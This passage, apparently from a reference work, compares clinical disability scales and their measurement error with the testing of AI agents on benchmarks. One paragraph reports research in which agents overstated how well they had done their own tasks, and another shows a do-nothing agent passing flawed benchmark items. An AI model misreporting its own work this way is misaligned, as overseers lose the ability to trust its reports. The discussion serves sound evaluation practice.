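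Katz and colleagues reported that this group usually contained fewer than 5% of patients. They could still rank these patients below A and B and above G, but not relative to the grades in between. These patients also tended to keep the same unusual pattern, which made changes easy to see. If the incontinent patient who cannot dress also becomes dependent in bathing, he moves to grade D, which is a clear decline.

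The 5% figure is weaker evidence for the order than it appears. Six yes-or-no items can produce 64 patterns. A strict Guttman scale allows seven of them, but Katz's grades cover 22, partly because dependence in any single activity counts as grade B. Patients who are independent in all six activities, or in none, fit any order.

A stricter measure is the coefficient of scalability, which compares the order with simple guessing. If *R* is the share of individual results that the order predicts correctly, and *M* is the share someone would get right by always guessing the more common result for each activity, then

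coefficient of scalability = (R − M) / (1 − M).

Suppose the order predicts 95% of results correctly and guessing predicts 80%. The coefficient is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, so using the order removes three-quarters of the mistakes made by guessing. Researchers conventionally accept a scale if its coefficient is 0.60 or above.

Hopman-Rock and colleagues quote coefficients that LaPlante calculated for a five-item version of Katz's list. The coefficients rose from 0.77 at ages 18 to 34 to 0.93 at 85 and over. They were 0.64 and 0.82 without people with the highest or lowest possible score, who could not break the order. The order is therefore clearer in old age, possibly because old people often decline generally, while a disabled young adult may have a single injury that affects only some activities.

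Even a good coefficient does not show that Katz found the right order. Lazaridis and colleagues (1994), in *Do Activities of Daily Living Have a Hierarchical Structure*, tried 360 orders on data from a national survey of Americans aged 70 and over who lived outside institutions. Katz's order passed the usual tests, but 103 orders met the minimum standard, and four were at least as good as Katz's. A smaller Swedish study, *Katz Index of Independence in ADL*, found that the results of 100 elderly hospital patients supported Katz's order, but the same results might have supported several others.

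Whether the order holds also depends on which activities are included. According to a description of the index from Brown University, walking and climbing stairs did not fit the order that the six activities follow. In *Multidimensionality in instrumental and basic activities of daily living*, Thomas, Rockwood and McDowell analysed answers from nearly 8,900 older Canadians about self-care and household activities together, and found that the activities did not lie on a single dimension.

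### From a fixed order to probabilities

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed a model in which a harder item is less likely to go well but never impossible. Each person has an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, *b*, on the same line. The probability of success depends only on the distance between them:

P = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. The unit of the line is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

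*The Structure and Stability of the Functional Independence Measure (FIM)* (Linacre, Heinemann and colleagues, 1994) gives difficulties for the FIM's items. The FIM scores each item on seven levels, so these difficulties are averages over the levels, and treating them as yes-or-no difficulties is a simplification. Eating has a difficulty of −1.19 logits and climbing stairs has a difficulty of 1.73. If a patient has an ability of 1 logit, that ability is 2.19 logits above the difficulty of eating, so the odds of eating unaided are exp(2.19), or about 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.90. The same ability is 0.73 logits below the difficulty of climbing stairs, so the patient's probability of climbing them unaided is 0.33.

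| Item | Difficulty at admission (logits) | Probability at θ = 1 | Probability at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | −1.19 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Bladder management | −0.54 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Transfer to bed or chair | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Bathing | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Dressing the lower body | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Walking | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Transfer to tub or shower | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
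| Stairs | 1.73 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

A strict Guttman scale rules out a patient who climbs stairs but can't eat unaided. Under the Rasch model, the probability of this pattern is 0.33 × 0.10, or about 3%, for the patient with an ability of 1. The opposite pattern, eating but not climbing, has a probability of about 61%. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two results are independent given the patient's ability, an assumption that later caused problems for the FIM.

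The table also suggests why Lazaridis and colleagues found so many workable orders, although they used different data. Bed transfers, bathing and dressing the lower body are within a quarter of a logit of each other in difficulty. With gaps this small, patients will often manage the supposedly harder activity and fail the easier one.

Benjamin Wright and John Linacre, two of the model's main advocates, argue in *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* (1989) that a yardstick is useful only if its markings stay the same whatever it measures. Likewise, an item's difficulty should stay the same whoever attempts it, and a person's ability should not depend on which items they attempt. In the example, every patient's odds of eating unaided are about 18.5 times their odds of climbing stairs. Real patients may not follow this pattern, so analysts have to check how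 well the data fit the model.

### Why ten points are not always ten points

The FIM's seven levels are ordinal, meaning they show an order but not necessarily equal distances. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, a ten-degree difference means the same anywhere. On the FIM, moving from total help to heavy help may take more or less improvement than moving from supervision to independence, and adding up 18 such scores doesn't make the steps equal.

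Even seconds may not measure ability on an interval scale. Wright and Linacre point out that the time a patient takes to cross a room is only raw data about mobility. Cutting the time from 60 seconds to 50 may take much less recovery than cutting it from 15 to 5.

Raw totals are most misleading near the top and bottom of the scale. Linacre and colleagues found that ten points at either extreme of the FIM's motor score represented four times as much change in logits as ten points in the middle. Because the total is bounded and the ability scale is not, the last few points at each end cover a wide range of ability.

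A conversion table published 25 years later in *The Functional Independence Measure 18-Item Version* (Maritz, Tennant and colleagues, 2019) shows much the same for the full 18-item FIM. The table converts each total score to logits. Going from 67 to 77 points adds 0.64 logits, while going from 116 to 126 adds 2.19, more than three times as much.

This can affect treatment. In *The use of raw scores from ordinal scales* (2012), an editorial in a rehabilitation journal, Grimby, Tennant and Tesio warn that patients near the top of a scale seem to slow down because each extra point takes more improvement. They argue that if staff then conclude that a patient has reached a plateau, they are probably wrong unless their own clinical judgement agrees.

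AI success rates have the same problem. An agent that improves from 95% to 99% gains ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.95/0.05), or 1.65 logits. One that improves from 50% to 54% gains 0.16 logits, about a tenth as much, although both rates rise by four percentage points. The better agent has got rid of four-fifths of its failures, and the other has got rid of 8% of them. (The calculation is exact for a single task, or for several equally hard ones, and only approximate for a mixed test.)

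Logits are useful for comparing how much two agents have improved, but a manager should plan staff time with raw failure counts. If a clerk repairs every failure, either improvement saves four repairs per hundred tasks. When nobody checks each result, the better agent's improvement matters more. If failures are independent, that agent's chance of completing 20 tasks without a mistake rises from 36% to 82%, while the weaker agent's stays close to zero.

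A perfect score has no finite value in logits, because the odds would be infinite. This is why Linacre and colleagues left out patients who were totally dependent at admission or completely independent at discharge. An agent that has passed every run can't be placed on the logit scale from its score alone, so the manager needs harder items to locate it or the rule of three to bound its failure rate.

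### The dispute over the FIM

Linacre and colleagues asked whether all 18 FIM items could be placed on a single scale. They used ratings of 14,799 patients at admission and discharge, including 6,412 people with stroke and 3,562 orthopaedic patients. They left out patients with missing ratings and those who used a wheelchair instead of walking.

The relative difficulty of the items changed between admission and discharge because patients recovered more physically than mentally. In the combined analysis, the difficulty of the memory item rose from −0.24 to 0.20, while that of bathing fell from 0.32 to 0.24. Memory had become harder relative to the physical items, so the same total score reflected a different mix of abilities at the two times. Linacre and colleagues solved this by splitting the FIM into a motor scale of 13 items and a cognitive scale of five. Within each scale, the difficulties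 were similar enough at admission and discharge to measure a patient's progress.

Some motor items still did not fit the model well. The researchers measured fit as the ratio of the actual variation in an item's ratings to the variation the model predicted. A ratio of 1.0 was ideal, and anything above 1.3 suggested that the item did not follow patients' general level. At admission, bladder management scored 1.7, stairs 1.6 and bowel management 1.4. Eating was at the 1.3 limit at admission and just over it at discharge.

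The stairs item partly measured how cautious the staff were. They only let patients try the stairs if they were confident it was safe, and the instructions at the time told them to give everyone else the lowest score. Bladder and bowel control depend on nerves as well as on the movement that most other items require.

Dickson and Köhler (1996), in *The multi-dimensionality of the FIM motor items precludes an interval scaling*, objected to the whole approach. They argued that a single scale implies that anyone who can climb stairs can also eat normally, which need not be true. A person with strong legs and paralysed hands would be a counterexample. They also analysed the motor scores of 515 consecutive rehabilitation patients and needed more than one underlying factor to explain the variation.

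Wright, Linacre and three colleagues, including the FIM developer Carl Granger, replied in *FIM measurement properties and Rasch model details* (1997) that a few patients or items that don't fit the model do not refute it. They pointed out that Dickson and Köhler's own analysis had one dominant factor, which explained 58.5% to 67.1% of the variation, depending on the sample. They also called the Rasch model a mathematical theorem, like that of Pythagoras, which data cannot disprove.

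The first point is a good answer to the argument about stairs, because the Rasch model gives probabilities and allows exceptions. The comparison with Pythagoras doesn't help much, because Dickson and Köhler were asking whether FIM scores meet the model's assumptions, and a theorem can't settle that. The percentages of variation are also weaker evidence than either side thought. *Past and present issues in Rasch analysis* (Lundgren Nilsson and Tennant, 2011) cites later work with simulated data, which found that such percentages are not a very informative test of whether a scale has one dimension.

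By then researchers had published more than 50 papers applying the Rasch model to the FIM, using almost every combination of methods on samples of 30 to 93,827 patients. These papers reached many different conclusions about which items to keep. Lundgren Nilsson and Tennant reproduced many of these conclusions from a single set of 340 stroke patients just by changing the method.

In their data, eight of the 13 motor items failed to fit at first. One reason was that, for some items, the step from one of the seven levels to the next represented more independence than the step above it. The researchers merged levels until the steps were in order. Only six items kept all seven levels, and five of the 13 items still failed to fit.

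The other reason was that some results remained linked after allowing for ability. If three items test whether a patient can walk different distances, someone who manages the longest must also manage the shorter ones, so the results are not three separate pieces of evidence. Lundgren Nilsson and Tennant added up the motor items within four groups (self-care, bladder and bowels, transfers, and getting around). The scale then fitted the model with every item included.

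In 2019, Maritz and colleagues re-examined whether all 18 items could form one scale. They selected 946 of 11,103 records from 23 Swiss clinics, covering the whole range of scores. The items did not fit one scale when analysed separately or in three, five or six groups of related items. The scores did fit when the researchers put alternate items into two groups, so that each group had both physical and cognitive items.

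Maritz and colleagues conclude that the FIM total measures one thing, functional independence. But their way of grouping items makes separate abilities harder to detect. Splitting an exam of 20 French questions and 20 maths questions into odd and even questions gives two halves whose scores agree well, even if ability in French has little to do with ability in maths. The 2019 result supports using the total as a broad summary for patients like these. It doesn't show that a patient who can climb stairs can also eat independently, and Maritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rank single items by difficulty.

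### Easy questions that AI models get wrong

Human self-care activities probably have a rough order of difficulty because they rely on overlapping physical abilities. *Losing the Ability in Activities of Daily Living in the Oldest Old*, from a study of people aged 85 and over in Newcastle, notes that researchers have grouped activities by the combinations of dexterity, balance and strength they need. An AI model has no body, and tasks that require similar abilities in people may not require similar abilities in a model.

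The best evidence comes from old, easy benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that developers tend to abandon a benchmark once models score 90 to 95%, and blame the remaining errors on faulty questions. To test that explanation, the researchers gave questions from 15 such benchmarks to several leading models. They inspected every question that any model got wrong, corrected mistakes in the answer key and removed unclear questions. They removed 26 of 300 primary-school maths problems, for example.

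Faulty questions explained more than half of the errors on most of the benchmarks, but the models also made many real errors. In mathematics, error rates mostly rose with difficulty. The weakest of the 24 models, Mistral Small, made one mistake on 421 of the simplest problems, 19 on 274 primary-school word problems and 62 on 268 high-school problems. Better models generally made fewer mistakes at every level.

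Success on harder tasks did not imply success on easier ones when the tasks were of different kinds. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, made two mistakes on the 268 high-school maths problems but 14 on 195 questions about what a word such as "it" refers to. In one of these questions, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models, including o3-mini, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee, a mistake few people who can do high-school maths would make.

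An item shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another group of the same overall ability. Clinical researchers look for it between men and women or between speakers of different languages, because it makes comparisons unfair. Results on the pronoun questions suggest a large difference of this kind between people and some AI models. Anyone who assumes that an agent can do whatever is easy for a clerk is assuming that no such difference exists.

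Models also differ in which easy questions they get wrong. Vendrow and colleagues gave several models a passage and asked which of two events happened second. Three models chose the first event more than 85% of the time, while others had no trouble with this type of question. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to round up even when a division left no remainder. When asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students needed, it calculated 737 and then answered 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number, a pattern that ranking tasks by human difficulty would not have led a tester to look for.

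Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already asked, in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, whether solving a hard problem guarantees solving an easier version of it. According to Vendrow and colleagues, models often failed the easier version even when they solved the harder one. This is more troubling than the results on the pronoun questions, because both versions require the same kind of reasoning.

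### Newer models

Those results come from models released by January 2025, and newer ones are much better. In a counting test in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came close to a Guttman scale. Apart from a few isolated slips, it counted lists exactly at every length up to 317 items, then began to fail within a narrow range of lengths. A tester who saw it count 300 items correctly could be fairly confident, though not certain, that it would also count 30 correctly.

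The same paper shows that an apparently trivial change can move that limit. One leading model counted up to 89 letters when commas separated them but only 19 when section signs (§) did. Extra reasoning rarely helped. Across 77 models that can run with or without it, the median change in the limit was zero, although the models used a median of 224 times as much text with it.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of reliability by the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model gets every problem right. If a model multiplies all pairs of numbers up to 50 correctly but makes one mistake with 51, its horizon is 50, even if it gets most larger products right. Users can tell from the horizon, but not from an average, which problem sizes they don't need to check. The measure is severe, because a single mistake on a tiny problem caps the score. The result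 also depends on the prompt, which in the multiplication example tells the model to give only the final number.

Small changes to ordinary instructions can cause failures too. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares normal accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on ten related versions of an instruction. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, and the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. Testing only one version of each instruction would make Qwen3-32B look much more dependable than it is.

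The gap between people and models is larger on visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), agents count objects in crowded pictures, follow tangled lines and look for differences between images. The best agent, Fable 5, got 50.6% right, far below the human range. All three agents failed every attempt at counting tangled loops. However, most of the attribute-transfer tasks became manageable when the agents wrote code to solve them.

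Puzzles that involve counting section signs or tangled loops are good evidence against assuming that everything easy for a person is easy for an AI system. Sceptics can reasonably object to using them as a measure of general usefulness, since no office needs an agent to do such counting. The pronoun and bus questions are much closer to office work, since an agent that misreads "it" in a customer's email may replace the wrong product.

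A manager also cannot rely on the agent to identify which tasks are safe. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and had them separately rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models rated the very hardest questions as hard, but below that level their ratings had little relation to whether they answered correctly. The researchers also added an irrelevant detail to some questions, which lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 21 points on questions that a model otherwise got right at least half the time.

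The irrelevant details did the most harm on questions that the models rated as easy. This may be partly because the models already failed many of the harder questions, so their accuracy had less room to fall. It is still a problem for an office, because real emails are full of irrelevant details and a manager is most likely to stop checking the jobs that look easy.

### One score for AI ability

Some evidence suggests that AI ability has a common element, as functional independence does. More capable models made fewer mistakes on Vendrow's easy questions. In the counting test, changing the separator changed the models' limits a lot, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, familiar answers were easier for both people and models. A buyer who knows nothing else about two agents should probably expect the generally stronger model to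 do better.

Some organisations go further and give each model a single score. In Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5 Pro (150.5) and Kimi K2.7 Code (150.1) are practically equal, and both have uncertainty ranges of about 147 to 157. But a mathematical method can place models on a single scale even if their abilities differ in several ways. GPT-5 Pro could be better at emails and Kimi at spreadsheets, and the index would not show it.

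Wright and Linacre discuss a similar problem with an exam that mixes medicine and law. An examination board that sets one pass mark for the total treats medical and legal knowledge as interchangeable, even if it doesn't mean to. That may be acceptable for some decisions, but nobody would choose a surgeon this way. Averaging an agent's scores for mathematics and for following instructions likewise treats those two abilities as interchangeable.

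Testing whether AI abilities fall on a single scale is harder than testing it for patients. According to figures that Lundgren Nilsson and Tennant quote from Linacre, a study needs about 243 people to estimate item difficulties to within half a logit with 99% confidence, or 108 if the items suit them perfectly. For AI, each model would count as one person. Vendrow and colleagues tested 24 models, and the Dutch study compared results under 27 model conditions. Running the same model 200 times doesn't help, because it only adds evidence about that model. Related models also tend to share mistakes, so even 243 models could provide much less information than 243 patients.

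Benchmarks are also poorly suited to finding failures on easy tasks, because their designers want items that separate strong models from weak ones. In the Dutch test, only four of the puzzles were solved in all 27 conditions, and another four were solved in none. The paper counts this as an advantage, but such a benchmark leaves out routine tasks, such as copying addresses and dates, that a firm still has to check.

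### What the total hides

If the nine items in the office battery followed a strict order of difficulty, a manager could tell from the total score which items an agent had failed. An agent that passed eight would have failed only the hardest. Without that order, a score of eight could result from any of nine failures, and a score of seven from any of 36 pairs of failures.

One agent can be much more useful than another with the same score. Suppose two agents both pass eight of the nine items. The first fails to reschedule meetings correctly, and the second fails to report when a step has gone wrong. The manager can give meetings back to an assistant and use the first agent for everything else. The second agent's failure affects every other item, because any job might stop halfway without anybody finding out.

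Clinicians need the result for each item even when the total score fits the Rasch model. Lundgren Nilsson and Tennant found that the FIM's three transfer items were so closely linked that they had to combine them for the statistical analysis, but they still wanted staff to record each one separately. Helping a patient on and off the toilet and helping the same patient into a bath take very different amounts of staff time, which can influence when the patient goes home.

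An order of difficulty can also shorten a test. In computerised adaptive testing, a program chooses each question according to how well the person has done so far, so someone who climbs stairs easily may never get a question about eating. Grimby, Tennant and Tesio recommend the method because it can give more precise results with fewer questions. With an office agent, the program might skip the easy items after the agent succeeds on a few hard ones, and the test would miss that the agent mixes up the first and second of two dates.

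The shortcut is also less valuable for AI. A nurse's time is expensive and patients get tired, but a firm can usually run all nine items automatically. It makes sense to run each one in several wordings, with a few irrelevant details added. The manager can still learn something about easier cases from hard cases of the same kind. An agent that handles complicated refunds correctly will probably handle simple ones, so simple refunds still need testing but may need fewer runs.

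Failure on an easy task also doesn't imply failure on harder ones. On a Guttman scale, somebody who fails an easy item fails every harder one, but o3-mini misread pronouns and still solved nearly all the high-school maths problems. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may likewise be capable of difficult work, though people sometimes conclude that it can't be. A firm that rejects an agent over one odd mistake may therefore give up good work on other tasks. Relying on a maths score carries the opposite risk, since the firm may end up accepting bad work on its emails.

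## How large is the measurement error?

A patient who scores 80 on the Barthel Index on Monday and 85 on Friday may have improved, or Friday's nurse may have scored more generously. An office agent that passes seven of its nine items one day and eight the next may be no better than before. To interpret either change, we need to know how much scores vary when ability stays the same. Clinical researchers have measured this variation for decades. AI scores vary for some of the same reasons, and many AI tests also have faults that repeating the test won't reveal.

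### How well do clinical scores hold up?

Clinical researchers check whether two raters give a patient the same score, whether the score stays the same on a retest soon afterwards, and whether the items on a scale go together. They often express agreement between raters or on retest as an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between scorings of the same patient).

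At an ICC of 1, repeated scorings always match. At 0.5, half of the variation in scores comes from the scoring. For single items, researchers often use kappa, which allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A weighted kappa also gives partial credit when the raters nearly agree.

Cronbach's alpha measures whether items go together, which researchers call internal consistency. If a scale has *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, alpha is roughly

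kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Longer scales get a high alpha more easily. If the average correlation between items is 0.5, five items give an alpha of 0.83 and thirteen give 0.93. A high alpha doesn't show that two raters would agree, because a lenient rater may be lenient on every item.

A Brown University review collects many of the published figures for the Katz and Barthel scales. *Reliability (inter-rater agreement) of the Barthel Index for assessment of stroke survivors* (2013) pooled ten studies with 543 participants. *The reliability of the functional independence measure* (Ottenbacher, Hsu and colleagues, 1996) combined 11 studies of the FIM with 1,568 patients. The retest figure for the Katz scale comes from Hopman-Rock and colleagues.

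| Scale | Agreement between raters | Retest | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz | Observers differed in one evaluation in 20 or fewer | 0.82 (five-item version) | Coefficient of scalability 0.74 to 0.88 |
| Barthel | Weighted kappa 0.93 | 35 of 41 patients within 10 points after three weeks | Alpha 0.87 to 0.92 |
| FIM | Median 0.95 | Median 0.95 | Alpha 0.93 to 0.95 |

Single items are less dependable than totals. In Ottenbacher's analysis, the median reliability of FIM items ranged from 0.90 for getting on and off the toilet to 0.61 for comprehension. Hamilton, Laughlin and colleagues, in *Interrater reliability of the 7-level functional independence measure (FIM)*, found an ICC of 0.96 for the total among 1,018 patients at 89 American facilities, but kappas of only 0.53 to 0.66 for the items. Part of the gap arises because their unweighted kappa treats a 6 against a 7 as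 complete disagreement. Raters' errors on different items also partly cancel out in the total, but this doesn't help a family that needs to know whether someone can manage the stairs.

The evidence behind these figures is weaker than it appears. Only two of the papers in the Barthel analysis were of high quality. Hopman-Rock and colleagues excluded 54 of their 140 articles as poor, and judged that only about 10% described their instrument properly and gave useful data on its reliability and validity in older people. Researchers also used the same technical terms with different meanings. The review's top-rated scale, the Canadian SMAF, was rated on six articles by only two first authors, one of whom had developed the scale. Similarly, Carl Granger, who helped develop the FIM, co-wrote both of the FIM studies above and Stineman, Shea and colleagues (1996), *The functional independence measure*,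 which found internal consistency of 0.86 to 0.97 for the motor and cognitive scales in 93,829 patients. Independent studies would be more convincing, though developers can do honest research on their own scales.

Training probably improves agreement. According to the Brown review, laypeople can learn to use the FIM in an hour. In Hamilton's study, raters at the 24 facilities that met the FIM data service's reliability criteria agreed more closely than raters across all 89 facilities. This supports testing raters before using their scores, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference, because the criteria selected facilities with reliable data.

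### Asking people or watching them

Scores also depend on the source of the information. The Brown review describes a comparison of four ways to complete the Barthel Index: asking the patient, using a nurse's observations from ordinary care, having a nurse test the patient, and having a physiotherapist test the patient. The four methods had no major disagreement for 60% of patients, and disagreed on one item for another 28%. Patients' own reports agreed least with the other methods.

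Patients may misreport without meaning to. Hopman-Rock and colleagues cite interviews in which people with tendonitis denied having trouble getting dressed because they had switched to clothes they could manage. Small changes in a question's wording can also change how many people report needing help. Relatives who answer for a patient also make errors, because they see only part of the day and may count watching over the patient as help, as the daughter in Katz's study did. Direct observation avoids many of these problems, but a patient may try harder when a nurse is watching.

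AI agents' reports on their own work also need checking. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents predict their own scores on scientific tasks, and the predictions were overconfident on average. Prompting the agents to check their work barely changed how they checked it, but giving them a tool that scored their answers made their predictions much more accurate. A firm should therefore look at the calendar to find out whether a meeting has moved, and treat the agent's claim that it has as a self-report.

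### How much must a score change?

An ICC is hard to use at the bedside because it has no units. The standard error of measurement, or SEM, converts it into points on the scale:

SEM = SD × √(1 − ICC),

where SD is the standard deviation of patients' scores. If the SD is 20 points and the ICC is 0.95, the SEM is 20 × √0.05, or about 4.5 points.

A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the error of the difference is √2 times as large. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the minimal detectable change, which measurement error alone would exceed only about 5% of the time:

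minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM.

In the example, this is about 12 points. The Barthel patient's 5-point gain, from 80 to 85, is well within it, even though a reliability of 0.95 sounds nearly perfect.

The ICC also depends on how much the patients in a study differ from one another. If the SEM stays at 4.5 points but the group's SD is only 10, the ICC falls to 0.80, even though the raters are as accurate as before. A scale with an excellent ICC in a hospital that treats every kind of patient may therefore look mediocre in a clinic for mild strokes.

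The smallest change an assessment can detect may differ from the smallest change that matters to the patient. *Establishing the minimal clinically important difference of the Barthel Index* (2007) estimated both the measurement error and the smallest important change on a 0-to-20 version of the index. The researchers asked 43 stroke inpatients to rate how much their everyday functioning had changed. The 20 patients whose ratings indicated the smallest important change had gained 1.85 points on average. Separately, retests of 56 people with long-standing strokes gave an SEM of 1.45 points.

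With that SEM, the minimal detectable change for one patient is about 4 points, or 20 on the 100-point version. The important change, 1.85 points, is less than half of that, so a patient can improve by an amount that matters to them but is too small to distinguish from measurement error. The researchers applied this threshold only to group averages, which is reasonable because averaging reduces the error. For 20 patients, measurement error would move the average change by more than 0.9 points only about one time in 20.

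### Where AI scores get their errors

A clinical retest cannot fully separate a patient's bad day from a rater's mistake. The two sources of error are easier to separate with an AI agent. A firm can have two graders score the saved record of one run to see how much the grading varies. It can then run the agent again from the same starting point, with no memory of the first attempt, to see how much the agent's performance varies.

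Wiedmann and colleagues measured the variation between runs on four tasks in astrophysics and genomics, each of which required an AI agent to find a published specialist model and write the code to use it. They varied the agent's instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time limit and underlying model, and ran each combination five times. In 42% of cases, the same set-up finished the task in some runs but not in others. Even among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between set-ups explained only 46% of the variation in scores, and the rest was variation between runs of the same set-up.

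That 46% is an ICC of 0.46 for a single run. If *r* is the ICC, the formula for alpha also gives the reliability of an average of *k* runs. Averaging five runs raises the reliability to 5 × 0.46 / (1 + 4 × 0.46), or about 0.81, which fits the researchers' advice to use about five. Matching the FIM's 0.95 would take more than 20 runs.

The set-up also affected scores. How much the researchers told the agent about the task, from nothing extra to a full recipe, affected scores more than the size of the model did. A firm buying one particular set-up wants to measure this effect along with the rest of the agent's performance. But if one supplier tested its agent with a recipe and another without, the difference in their scores is weak evidence of which model is better.

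Simulated users are another source of variation. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has one AI agent build a customer service agent, then scores that agent by how well it serves simulated customers. A simulated customer who leaves out an order number can make a good agent fail, much as a confusing instruction from a nurse can make a capable patient fail. Running the same agent with a different simulator and having a person read some of the failed conversations would show how often this happens.

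*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI researchers report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) beside every accuracy score. The team ran agents up to 64 times per question. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, GPT-4o with web search got 6.6% right with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 got 44.2% right with an ICC of 0.63.

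The ICC that Mustahsan and colleagues use compares tasks, whereas the clinical ICC compares patients, so it has to be read differently. An agent that always passes half its tasks and always fails the other half has an ICC of 1. If a new version passes every task 95% of the time, its ICC is 0, because every task is equally hard for it. Mustahsan and colleagues say that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, but that rule would reject this improvement from 50% to 95%. The variation on each task is worth reporting, but a low ICC alone is no reason to distrust an agent.

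### How many tasks does a comparison need?

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 independent tasks and succeed about 80% of the time. The standard error of each success rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Using 4 as the SEM in the clinical formula gives 1.96 × √2 × 4, or about 11 points. The agents must differ by about that much before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For a 5-point difference to meet the same criterion, each agent would need to attempt about 490 tasks.

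Giving both agents the same tasks can reveal smaller differences. Suppose one passes 84 and the other 76. If the first alone passes 10 tasks and the second alone passes 2, McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, gives

(|10 − 2| − 1)² / (10 + 2) = 4.1.

This is just above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the agents had instead disagreed on 32 tasks, split 20 to 12, the result would be 1.5, and the same 8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

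For a fixed total number of runs, adding tasks usually reduces the error more than repeating them. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when results vary much more between tasks than between runs of the same task, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Estimating pass^k still requires repeated runs.

Measurement error doesn't show whether a difference matters in practice. If two agents were each tested on 10,000 tasks, a gap of little more than one percentage point would be detectable, but a firm with 50 invoices a week would save only about one repair every two weeks by using the better agent. Stroke researchers asked patients what counted as an important change, and the staff who correct an office agent's work should be asked the same question.

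### When the test itself is wrong

Averaging more runs reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the test is wrong in the same way every time. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven of them, an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. The scoring in seven of the ten could count a failure as a success, or the reverse.

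Their most striking example comes from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. The do-nothing agent would get the same score every time, so a check of measurement reliability would not detect the problem.

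Katz's observers counted a patient who refused a task as not doing it, so they would not have given credit for inaction. The office battery could easily make that mistake. If half the refund requests in the test break the rules, and the grader checks only whether money has moved, an agent that has crashed scores 50%. The item should also require the customer to receive the correct reason for a refusal. Running an agent that does nothing through the whole battery is an easy way to find such faults.

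Scoring errors can also make agents look worse than they are. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks for agents that use websites and desktop software. They found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of cases, the agent had succeeded but the automatic check missed it. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On WorkArena, they found no wrong verdicts among the 24 they examined.

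If those averages applied to an agent that passed 80 of 100 tasks, about 2 of its 20 failures would really be successes. For an agent that passed only 20, 8 or 9 of its 80 failures would be, so this kind of error can exaggerate the gap between strong and weak agents. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how many recorded successes were wrong.

Their audit also tested AI models as graders. Two models from different companies, given the same written instructions and screenshots, disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of the 150 cases. Many of these disagreements may have been only about the type, which had nine categories. Two groups of people then independently reviewed all 74 cases and 30 of the others. Zhu and colleagues found a clearer mistake in the web benchmark WebArena, where a model grader accepted empty replies as correct on tasks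 with the answer "N/A".

A firm that uses a model as a grader should test it on runs that people have already scored, similar to how hospitals test FIM raters. Percentage agreement alone can mislead. If the model and a person each pass 90% of runs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

### When to test again

Clinicians reassess patients as they recover, often at admission and discharge, and can time the assessments to the course of the illness. An AI agent may stay the same for months and then change overnight when the developer replaces the model. The new version may be better on average but worse on one item.

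When a firm switches models, settings that suited the old one may not suit the new one. Wiedmann and colleagues found that information mattered most for the open models they tested, but time mattered most for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also made about a fifth as many tool errors as the largest open model but scored lower overall. A firm that switched from that model to Sonnet 5 and tracked only error messages would have wrongly concluded that performance had improved.

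The test can also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in the OSWorld benchmark no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 percentage points. Anyone comparing its new score with an old one would have concluded that the agent had got worse.

The retest rules below are a suggestion made for this reference.

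| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model, its scaffold or its standing instructions | Run the whole battery |
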